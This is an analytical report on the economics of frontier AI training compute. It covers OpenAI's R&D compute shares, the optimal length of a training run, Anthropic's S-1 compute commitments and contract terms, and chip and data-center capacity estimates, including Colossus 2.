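|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Epoch AI estimates a 10% chance that the true value is below each low estimate and a 10% chance that it is above each high one. The geometric midpoints give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. These chip-hours are consistent with the estimate of 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, since reaching that total would require a plausible 32% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

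That leaves roughly $90 million for all the other models. Epoch AI estimated their training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The high and low values for the video model Sora Turbo differ by a factor of 100.

Other assumptions would change the 9.6% without changing the conclusion. If OpenAI amortised its research compute over four years, the estimate of R&D spending rises to $7 billion and the share of final runs falls to 7%. If every input for GPT-4.5 was at its high estimate, the run cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of R&D. The spending figures are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter. They leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so inference for all users cost more than $1.8 billion.

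Final training runs probably account for a larger share of a developer's computing operations than of its compute spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers wait for results, fix bugs and restart failed jobs.

Two smaller developers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Over the year that each estimate covers, MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai only $216 million.

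One might expect a company behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because it can copy methods that others have already tested. Of MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax fits this expectation, and its figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, close to Z.ai's.

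Anthropic also uses most of its compute for R&D. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. At OpenAI in 2024, inference took about 26%.

Experiments on this scale can be worth the money because a large run is hard to correct once it has started. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said a developer needs to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. For a single model, using 90% of R&D compute on experiments beats using all of it on the run only if the experiments make the run more than ten times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve about threefold a year, or tenfold in just over two years. A developer that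 stopped experimenting could therefore train a much larger model next year and still fall behind soon afterwards, unless it copied its rivals.

### The longest run that makes sense

A longer run performs more operations, but for a given release date it also has to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. Suppose that a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L starts L before the date. Compared with the chips and methods available on the date itself, each hour of that run is worth only e^(−gL) as much. This gives:

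**effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)**

"Effective compute" weights operations by how much performance they produce. Its derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is positive when L is less than 1/g and negative when L is greater, so effective compute peaks at L = 1/g.

Epoch AI applies this model assuming that methods improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. The combined continuous rate of improvement is the sum of the natural logarithms of these two factors, 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year. The longest sensible training run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

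Epoch AI had earlier put the limit at about 15 months, which corresponds to a rate of 0.8, or a combined improvement in chips and algorithms of 2.2-fold a year. If chips were improving at the same 1.35-fold rate, algorithms were improving by only about 1.65-fold. The faster estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to explain the cut from 15 months to 9.

It is also the most uncertain input. Epoch AI's interval for it runs from twofold to sixfold a year, which alone would move the limit from about 12 months at the low end to just under 6 months at the high end. Epoch AI's full interval for the longest run is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

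The model assumes that a developer fixes its chips and methods when the run begins. Epoch AI thinks this is too strict for chips because engineers can add newly delivered ones during a run, so it leaves growing budgets out of the calculation. If a developer could not add chips and its training budget grew 3.5-fold a year, waiting to start would be much more attractive and the limit would fall to 4.5 months.

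Another assumption, that the developer's chips have no other use, matters more for forecasting. At the peak, an extra day of training adds nothing to effective compute, so a developer that also needs chips for experiments and customers should stop well before then. A 90-day run achieves 67% of the maximum effective compute with about a third of the chip time. Nine months is better read as an upper limit on how long runs will last than as a prediction.

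Once training runs stop getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, a developer would have to multiply its training cluster's computing power each year by a factor 1.4 times as large as before to keep training compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI suggests that developers could build clusters faster or spread one run over several sites.

The ceiling could also fall if methods began to improve faster. If they improved tenfold a year, the longest sensible training run would shrink to 4.6 months, and a cluster of a given size would complete only about half as many operations in that time. Faster research could therefore make the largest runs smaller while models kept improving.

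### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 was larger

OpenAI's decisions between 2024 and 2026 involved all these trade-offs. It probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, on a Microsoft cluster in Arizona. Epoch AI believes this was an attempt at GPT-5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

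By then, developers had found a way to improve models with less compute. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and required only a hundredth as much additional compute.

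Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. The ratio matters more than the amounts, which Epoch AI calls rough and which vary with the test used to compare models. (Its own inputs for GPT-4.5 imply a cost closer to $390 million.)

This explains why a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably did not. Each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes more time and compute with a larger model. The techniques were new and needed a lot of testing, as well as more training tasks than OpenAI yet had. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at programming.

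OpenAI may also have wanted cheaper inference. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one for its users.

OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. On one estimate, inference took 44% of the company's compute, which would have left about 280,000 GPUs for everything else. A run on 200,000 GPUs would have used 70% of that remainder for around three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible".

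Even 200,000 H100s may be too few. At 35% utilisation, completing 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes about 370,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 190,000 in 8-bit. Unless it trained in 8-bit, OpenAI would have had to divert chips from serving its customers.

Other developers made similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Even a forecaster with good information about OpenAI's budget would have missed the change. GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of R&D compute spending in 2024. The same share of the $9 billion projected for 2025 would have paid for a $700 million run, but OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5 instead.

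Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this was temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its main argument was that post-training could not keep using so little compute. On one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. The next tenfold increase would then multiply the compute for the whole run by 5.5, and further gains from post-training would take at least as much compute as gains from pretraining.

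OpenAI would also have many more chips by then, including those at its Abilene site. But Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good pretraining data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could keep runs small for longer.

The prediction was correct. Axios reported that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever when it released the model in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Astra took 4.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Even its low estimate for Astra, 3.9×10²⁶ FLOP for a 60-day run, is almost twice its estimate for GPT-4.5.

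The prediction was fairly safe, however, because Epoch AI said only that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, without giving a figure, and OpenAI was about to receive several times as many chips. Astra used just under 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the old pattern of hundredfold growth per generation, two generations would have meant 10,000 times as much.

The outcome also gives some support to Epoch AI's reasoning. Aidan Clark of OpenAI said at the launch that, on tests the company runs during pretraining, Astra improved more over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol had over earlier models (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). That suggests additional pretraining was again worth the compute, though OpenAI had a strong incentive to make such a claim at launch. Without a compute figure for Astra's reinforcement learning, outsiders cannot tell whether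 post-training used as much compute as Epoch AI expected.

Astra's price is another hint that OpenAI accepted a larger model this time. Developers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 李 in *“欢迎进入AGI时代”！OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra*. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, but OpenAI could equally have charged more because Astra was better.

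### Inputs that only the developer has

Economic models of this kind are most useful for setting limits and predicting the direction of change. They give good reasons to expect that training runs will last less than a year and that compute will move towards whichever stage of development yields the most improvement per unit of compute. Predicting the size of a run requires figures that developers keep private.

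The division depends partly on how much use a developer expects. In the example above, the best number of parameters falls by half or more, depending on whether users send a trillion tokens or a hundred trillion, and a developer has to guess the figure before it has a product to sell. The division also depends on the return from the next round of experiments. OpenAI's researchers had evidence in 2024 that reinforcement learning was improving models with little compute, months before outsiders could work out what that meant for GPT-5. A developer also knows how long it can wait while competitors release new models.

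Management decisions can free up compute suddenly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that the company was so short of compute that it had to choose between projects. He said it cancelled its video product, Sora, because it could not make Sora a priority. He also said that much of the compute behind Astra went into safety and alignment, but he did not give an amount.

The share of compute spending that goes to a developer's largest run varies too much to fill these gaps. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Astra's pretraining would cost less than 3% of that even at 2024 rental prices, and around 1% if rental prices have fallen in line with the cost of computing power.

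Even an exact count of a developer's chips would leave a wide range of possible sizes for a training run. In the worked example, Astra's training run used 6.8×10²⁶ FLOP, or about 15% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running for 90 days. Half of OpenAI's chips running for 8.6 months would give 6.6×10²⁷ FLOP, almost ten times as much. At fivefold annual growth, the record for training compute would take about 17 months to increase that much.

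## What company accounts, contracts and executives reveal

A developer must buy computing power, usually a year or more ahead, before it can decide how large its next training run will be. Those purchases leave a public record of contracts, debts and, since 2026, stock market filings. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, listed its shares in June. The most detailed document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

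### Buying compute before demand is known

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its largest cloud contracts require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of its customers have not committed to minimum payments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

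Suppose a developer has to order next year's compute today. Demand will be either low ($20 billion of compute) or high ($60 billion). Each dollar of compute that customers use brings in two dollars of revenue.

| Order | Profit if demand is low | Profit if demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $60 billion | −$20 billion | $60 billion |

If demand is low, the developer ends up $40 billion worse off with the large order than with the small one. If demand is high, the small order costs it $40 billion in missed profit. The large order has the higher expected profit when the chance of high demand is above 50%. More generally:

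**break-even chance = loss from buying too much ÷ (loss from buying too much + loss from buying too little)**

Contract terms and longer-run consequences can change the break-even chance a lot. The table below shows variations on the example, with losses in billions of dollars. It assumes that bankruptcy, or permanently losing customers to a rival, would cost the developer a further $100 billion.

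| Situation | Loss from buying too much | Loss from buying too little | Break-even chance of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only next year's profit matters | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Missing capacity is available later at a 50% premium | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| The developer can cancel unused capacity after three months | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Buying too much bankrupts the developer | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Buying too little loses customers for good | 40 | 140 | 22% |

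According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that too little computing capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company without the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

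This rule is very cautious. A developer that follows it strictly buys an extra unit of compute only if the chance of needing it is at least 90%, which makes sense if buying too much costs nine times as much as buying too little. Profit margins alone would produce a much lower ratio, only 1.5 at the 40% gross margin that The Information reported for Anthropic in 2025. The risk of bankruptcy presumably explains most of the difference.

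Amodei also said that some rivals, whom he did not name, were taking too much risk. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt by buying compute for growth that arrived just a year late. For example, a developer with $25 billion in revenue that expects fourfold growth might commit to $50 billion of compute for the following year. If its revenue stayed at $25 billion, its compute bill would be twice its revenue.

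OpenAI has put more weight on the risk of buying too little compute. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued in January 2026 that revenue and compute had both roughly tripled each year since 2023, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The parallel growth is weak evidence that compute brings in customers, because a company that expects more customers also buys more compute. The compute shortage that led OpenAI to cancel Sora is better evidence.

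Companies that bought computing power early have so far benefited from strong demand. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before, and the company acknowledged in its filing that it had underestimated its compute needs. A developer that plans for the 10th percentile of forecast demand should expect to run short of compute most of the time.

Anthropic paid for the shortfall in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying this compute "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not disclose the premium, but at just 13% it would equal the quarter's operating loss.

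A rival's order can change how much capacity a developer should buy, even if the developer's forecast of demand stays the same. When every company is short of capacity, customers have nowhere better to go. Once a competitor has capacity to spare, customers can switch to it, so buying too little becomes more costly and the break-even chance falls. The competitor faces the same pressure, so both may order more than they would have alone, and both lose money if demand turns out low.

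Competition to build better models adds to this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI development. A company that believes this has a reason to buy extra compute for research even when no customers need it.

### What Anthropic has spent

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as one expense. Press coverage of its filing gives this figure for some quarters. The figures for the other quarters can be calculated from half-year totals, such as those in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or from the ratios of compute cost to revenue that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from the prospectus.

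| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.77 |
| Q3 and Q4 2025 together | About $5.0 billion | $3.4 billion | About $1.46 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.71 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

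Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. The filing supports the figure for Anthropic, whose compute expense was 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but its compute spending of about $7 billion in 2024 and its commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 imply that spending is growing 2.7-fold a year.

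Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that increase came from higher prices for short-term capacity, so the company's computing power grew by less. Forecasters who use spending to measure compute will tend to overestimate growth when developers are bidding against one another for scarce chips.

None of the coverage gives a reliable split of compute spending between research and serving customers. Downing estimates that less than a third went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least $6 billion for research and development. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research compute for the same six months. These add up to $12.1 billion, more than the total compute expense of $8.9 billion, so the research figure probably includes salaries and other costs. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI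 estimates $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference.

Capital expenditure, the usual measure of investment in AI, captures little of what a company spends on computing power if it rents most of it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, equal to about a twentieth of its compute bill. Its suppliers own most of the chips and buildings it uses and record the investment in their own accounts.

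### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic has promised to pay much more for future compute than it has spent so far. The October version of its prospectus left the overall total blank, so journalists calculated their own totals, which included different items. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combined $417 billion of signed deals with an estimate for extra capacity on Google's chips. Anthropic supplied its own total in November.

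| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google chips delivered in 2028–2031 |
| $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud contracts alone, or cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Parekh, 28 October | Contracts and leases, added up by partner |
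| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The last figure is the best one to use, because Anthropic calculated it and it covers both purchases and leases. Almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. It excludes payments that depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver and at what price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts these at a further $150–175 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

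Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same filing. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at that date and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By 30 June 2026 the purchase commitments had risen to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, and later agreements added about $245 billion. Some of these amounts overlap, so adding them overstates the total. Even someone with full access to Anthropic's contracts at the end of 2025 would have seen only about an eighth of the commitments it had ten months later.

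The $900.9 billion is spread over 19 years. Anthropic's amended filing divides it into three periods.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026. The $70.7 billion due over the following year is a little more than three times as much, which is close to its recent growth rate. The yearly average for the period after that is only two-thirds higher, whereas fourfold growth would take the bill to $283 billion in the second year alone. This does not mean that Anthropic expects its growth to stop, because chips have a lead time of 12 to 18 months and it has not yet ordered most of those it might use in 2029. The commitments are therefore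 a useful guide to its compute in 2027 but only a partial one after that.

Anthropic also orders buildings and power before chips. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". Its chip leases through Broadcom, a semiconductor company, run for five years, while some power and data center arrangements run for 20. Most of the money due in the 2040s must therefore be for power and buildings, and nobody can yet know which chips those buildings will contain.

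### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

A commitment is better evidence of future compute if neither side can easily end it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describe the terms of the largest cloud contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
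| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | A serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | At most $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The three contracts with minimum payments come to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the November total. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Kahn's total adds it to the others, which mixes money Anthropic must pay with money it may never spend.

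SpaceX disclosed an earlier version of its deal with Anthropic in the prospectus for its own listing. Anthropic was to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centers, and either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said SpaceX had asked for this clause in case it wanted the capacity back. Under later agreements, the payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic would then pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as a year of all its compute spending at the third-quarter rate.

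The no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027. With 90 days' notice, both agreements could be over by the end of June. Even if Anthropic paid the full monthly rate from October 2026 until then, it would pay about $28 billion, less than a quarter of the headline figure.

The clause matters for forecasts of both companies' training runs. SpaceX also disclosed in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. If it needed more compute for Grok, it could take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity within a few months. A forecaster who counts the SpaceX capacity as Anthropic's until 2029 could therefore be wrong about both developers, even if the forecaster knows the exact number of chips.

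### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic's annual accounts for 2023 to 2025 are the most reliable source here because outside auditors have checked them. The 2026 accounts are unaudited but still more reliable than a press release, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. The schedule of payments after 2027 is a projection, and later deals will change it.

The filing also provides a check on earlier leaks. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which rely on reporting by The Information, add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic's actual compute expense that year was 160% of its $4.6 billion revenue, or about $7.4 billion, so the estimate was only about 8% too low. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and the figure in the amended filing was $16.96 billion.

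Leaks about contracts have been harder to confirm. Press reports put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. The October filing gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over just over seven years, or about $16 billion a year. Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. The larger one might, for instance, include the Google chips that Anthropic leaves out of its total.

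A binding contract can also fail if either side becomes unable to meet its obligations. Anthropic can clearly pay for the next year. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. After that, its ability to pay depends on revenue growth and outside finance. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most.

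Suppliers can fall behind too. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. If Microsoft failed to deliver, Anthropic would owe less but would also have less compute for training.

Announcements without a contract are the weakest evidence, though some come true. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan. Lenders provided much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and about $35 billion went towards Google's chips. Broadcom agreed to support much of this chip financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying.

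OpenAI's long-run spending target fell. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The periods differ, so the cut was smaller than the totals suggest. Spread evenly, the first figure is $175 billion a year and the second, over the five years from 2026 to 2030, is $120 billion a year, a reduction of nearly a third. A forecaster who had used the first figure to project spending in 2030 would have had to revise the projection within three months.

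### Why spending sets only a ceiling

Spending limits the size of a training run because a developer cannot use compute it has not paid for. But the limit is very loose, because the largest run takes only a small and variable share of the year's spending. That share was about 6% for GPT-4.5 and probably 1–3% for Astra.

The next table calculates a range of shares of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for the year to September 2027. It uses the worked example for Astra, in which a run of 6.8×10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $1 billion at 2024 rental prices.

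| Use of the year's compute | Cost of the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the total | $0.7 billion | 4.8×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3% of the total | $2.1 billion | 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 6% of the total | $4.2 billion | 2.9×10²⁷ FLOP |
| All of it for 90 days | $17 billion | 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP |
| All of it for 8.6 months | $51 billion | 3.4×10²⁸ FLOP |

Anthropic's budget for the year is therefore compatible with a run smaller than Astra or one 50 times Astra's size. If rents have halved since 2024, every figure in the last column doubles, but the range stays proportionally as wide.

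Anthropic also could not easily reach the top of the range. It would have to stop serving the customers whose payments cover the bill, and combine four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, spread across many data centers belonging to different suppliers. Its largest practical training run depends on how many chips of one kind it can connect, a number that is not in the accounts.

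Spending growth has a similar weakness as a guide to the growth of training runs. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in spending becomes sixfold growth in compute, and OpenAI's threefold growth becomes 4.5-fold. If prices don't fall, compute grows only as fast as spending. OpenAI's largest runs grew only about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-4.5 and Astra, slower than its compute on either assumption. Inference and experiments probably took a growing share of the company's chips over that period, and they could do so again in another year of threefold spending growth.

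## What chips, data centers and power supplies reveal

Developers can only train models on chips that have been manufactured, in data centers with enough electricity to run them. A gigawatt data center usually takes more than a year to build and is too large to hide. Anyone who tracks chip sales and construction can therefore estimate an upper limit on the size of training runs one to three years ahead, even if developers reveal nothing about their plans.

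### Counting the chips

Chip designers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. According to the *Methodology* for its chip sales data, Epoch AI splits the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report among their chip types, then divides each type's revenue by its price to estimate the number sold. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. At $25,000 each, that comes to $19.8 billion.

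Estimates for companies other than Nvidia are rougher. The estimate for one of Google's newer chips in the same quarter ranges from 16,000 to 72,000 units, and the estimates for Amazon's chips come with no range. Because Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the total computing power, the world total is known more precisely than most of the figures that make it up.

Chips also differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. Nvidia sold about 274,000 of its much slower H20 chips that quarter, which added only 41,000 H100-equivalents.

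Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports faster growth at Google's chip supplier, Broadcom, which shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

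Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Not all of them were running, because chips take time to deliver and install. About 16 million were in operation if that takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

### Measuring a data center from above

The next step is to find where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful of these for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using specifications for hundreds of products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans. It then calculates:

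**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, its model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

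Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

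Permits help fill gaps in what is known about data centers. Local authorities in the United States usually require an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures for the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts.

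Data centers with similar power capacity can differ greatly in computing speed because they use different chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Google's Fort Wayne site at 173 megawatts and 383,000 H100-equivalents, and a Huawei site at Horinger in China at 170 megawatts and only 81,000. Google's chips do almost five times as much computing per watt. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes the types the owner was probably installing at the time.

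Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The missing compute matters less for the largest training runs, because small sites are the hardest to find. The database could still be missing a large site outside the United States.

### Colossus 2 as a worked example

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is easier to measure than most sites because SpaceX gave chip numbers in its stock market prospectus. The timeline below combines dates and estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) with a later revision.

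| Date | Development | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Builders clear land beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | First 110,000 chips | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000, of a newer type | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI revises its estimate upwards | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

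SpaceX's figures agree well with the satellite images. The prospectus gave 210 megawatts for the first group of chips, and the 121 chillers Epoch AI counted in September 2025 could cool about 200 megawatts. In June 2026, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the power equipment about 900, compared with 946 megawatts calculated from the number of chips.

Elon Musk had said the site was running at a gigawatt. In January 2026, Epoch AI found from the images that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for that load, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May. By mid-June its computing equipment alone accounted for 946 megawatts, and cooling brought the total above a gigawatt, roughly on schedule.

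In September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated the site's power at 946 megawatts. That corresponds to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, for a total of 2.2×10²¹ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, the site could complete a training run of 6.0×10²⁷ FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic, it could complete a run half that size, 3.0×10²⁷ FLOP, which is still about three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. November's revision raises both run sizes by a third.

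### How fast the ceiling is rising

The computing power of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The trend rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect possible errors, 90% of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record measured in power has doubled only every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Chips that do more computation per watt have therefore contributed about 1.4-fold annual growth in computing power.

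Growth of 3.3-fold a year is too slow to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute by itself. If training runs also kept lengthening at their past rate, training compute would still grow only about 4.6-fold a year.

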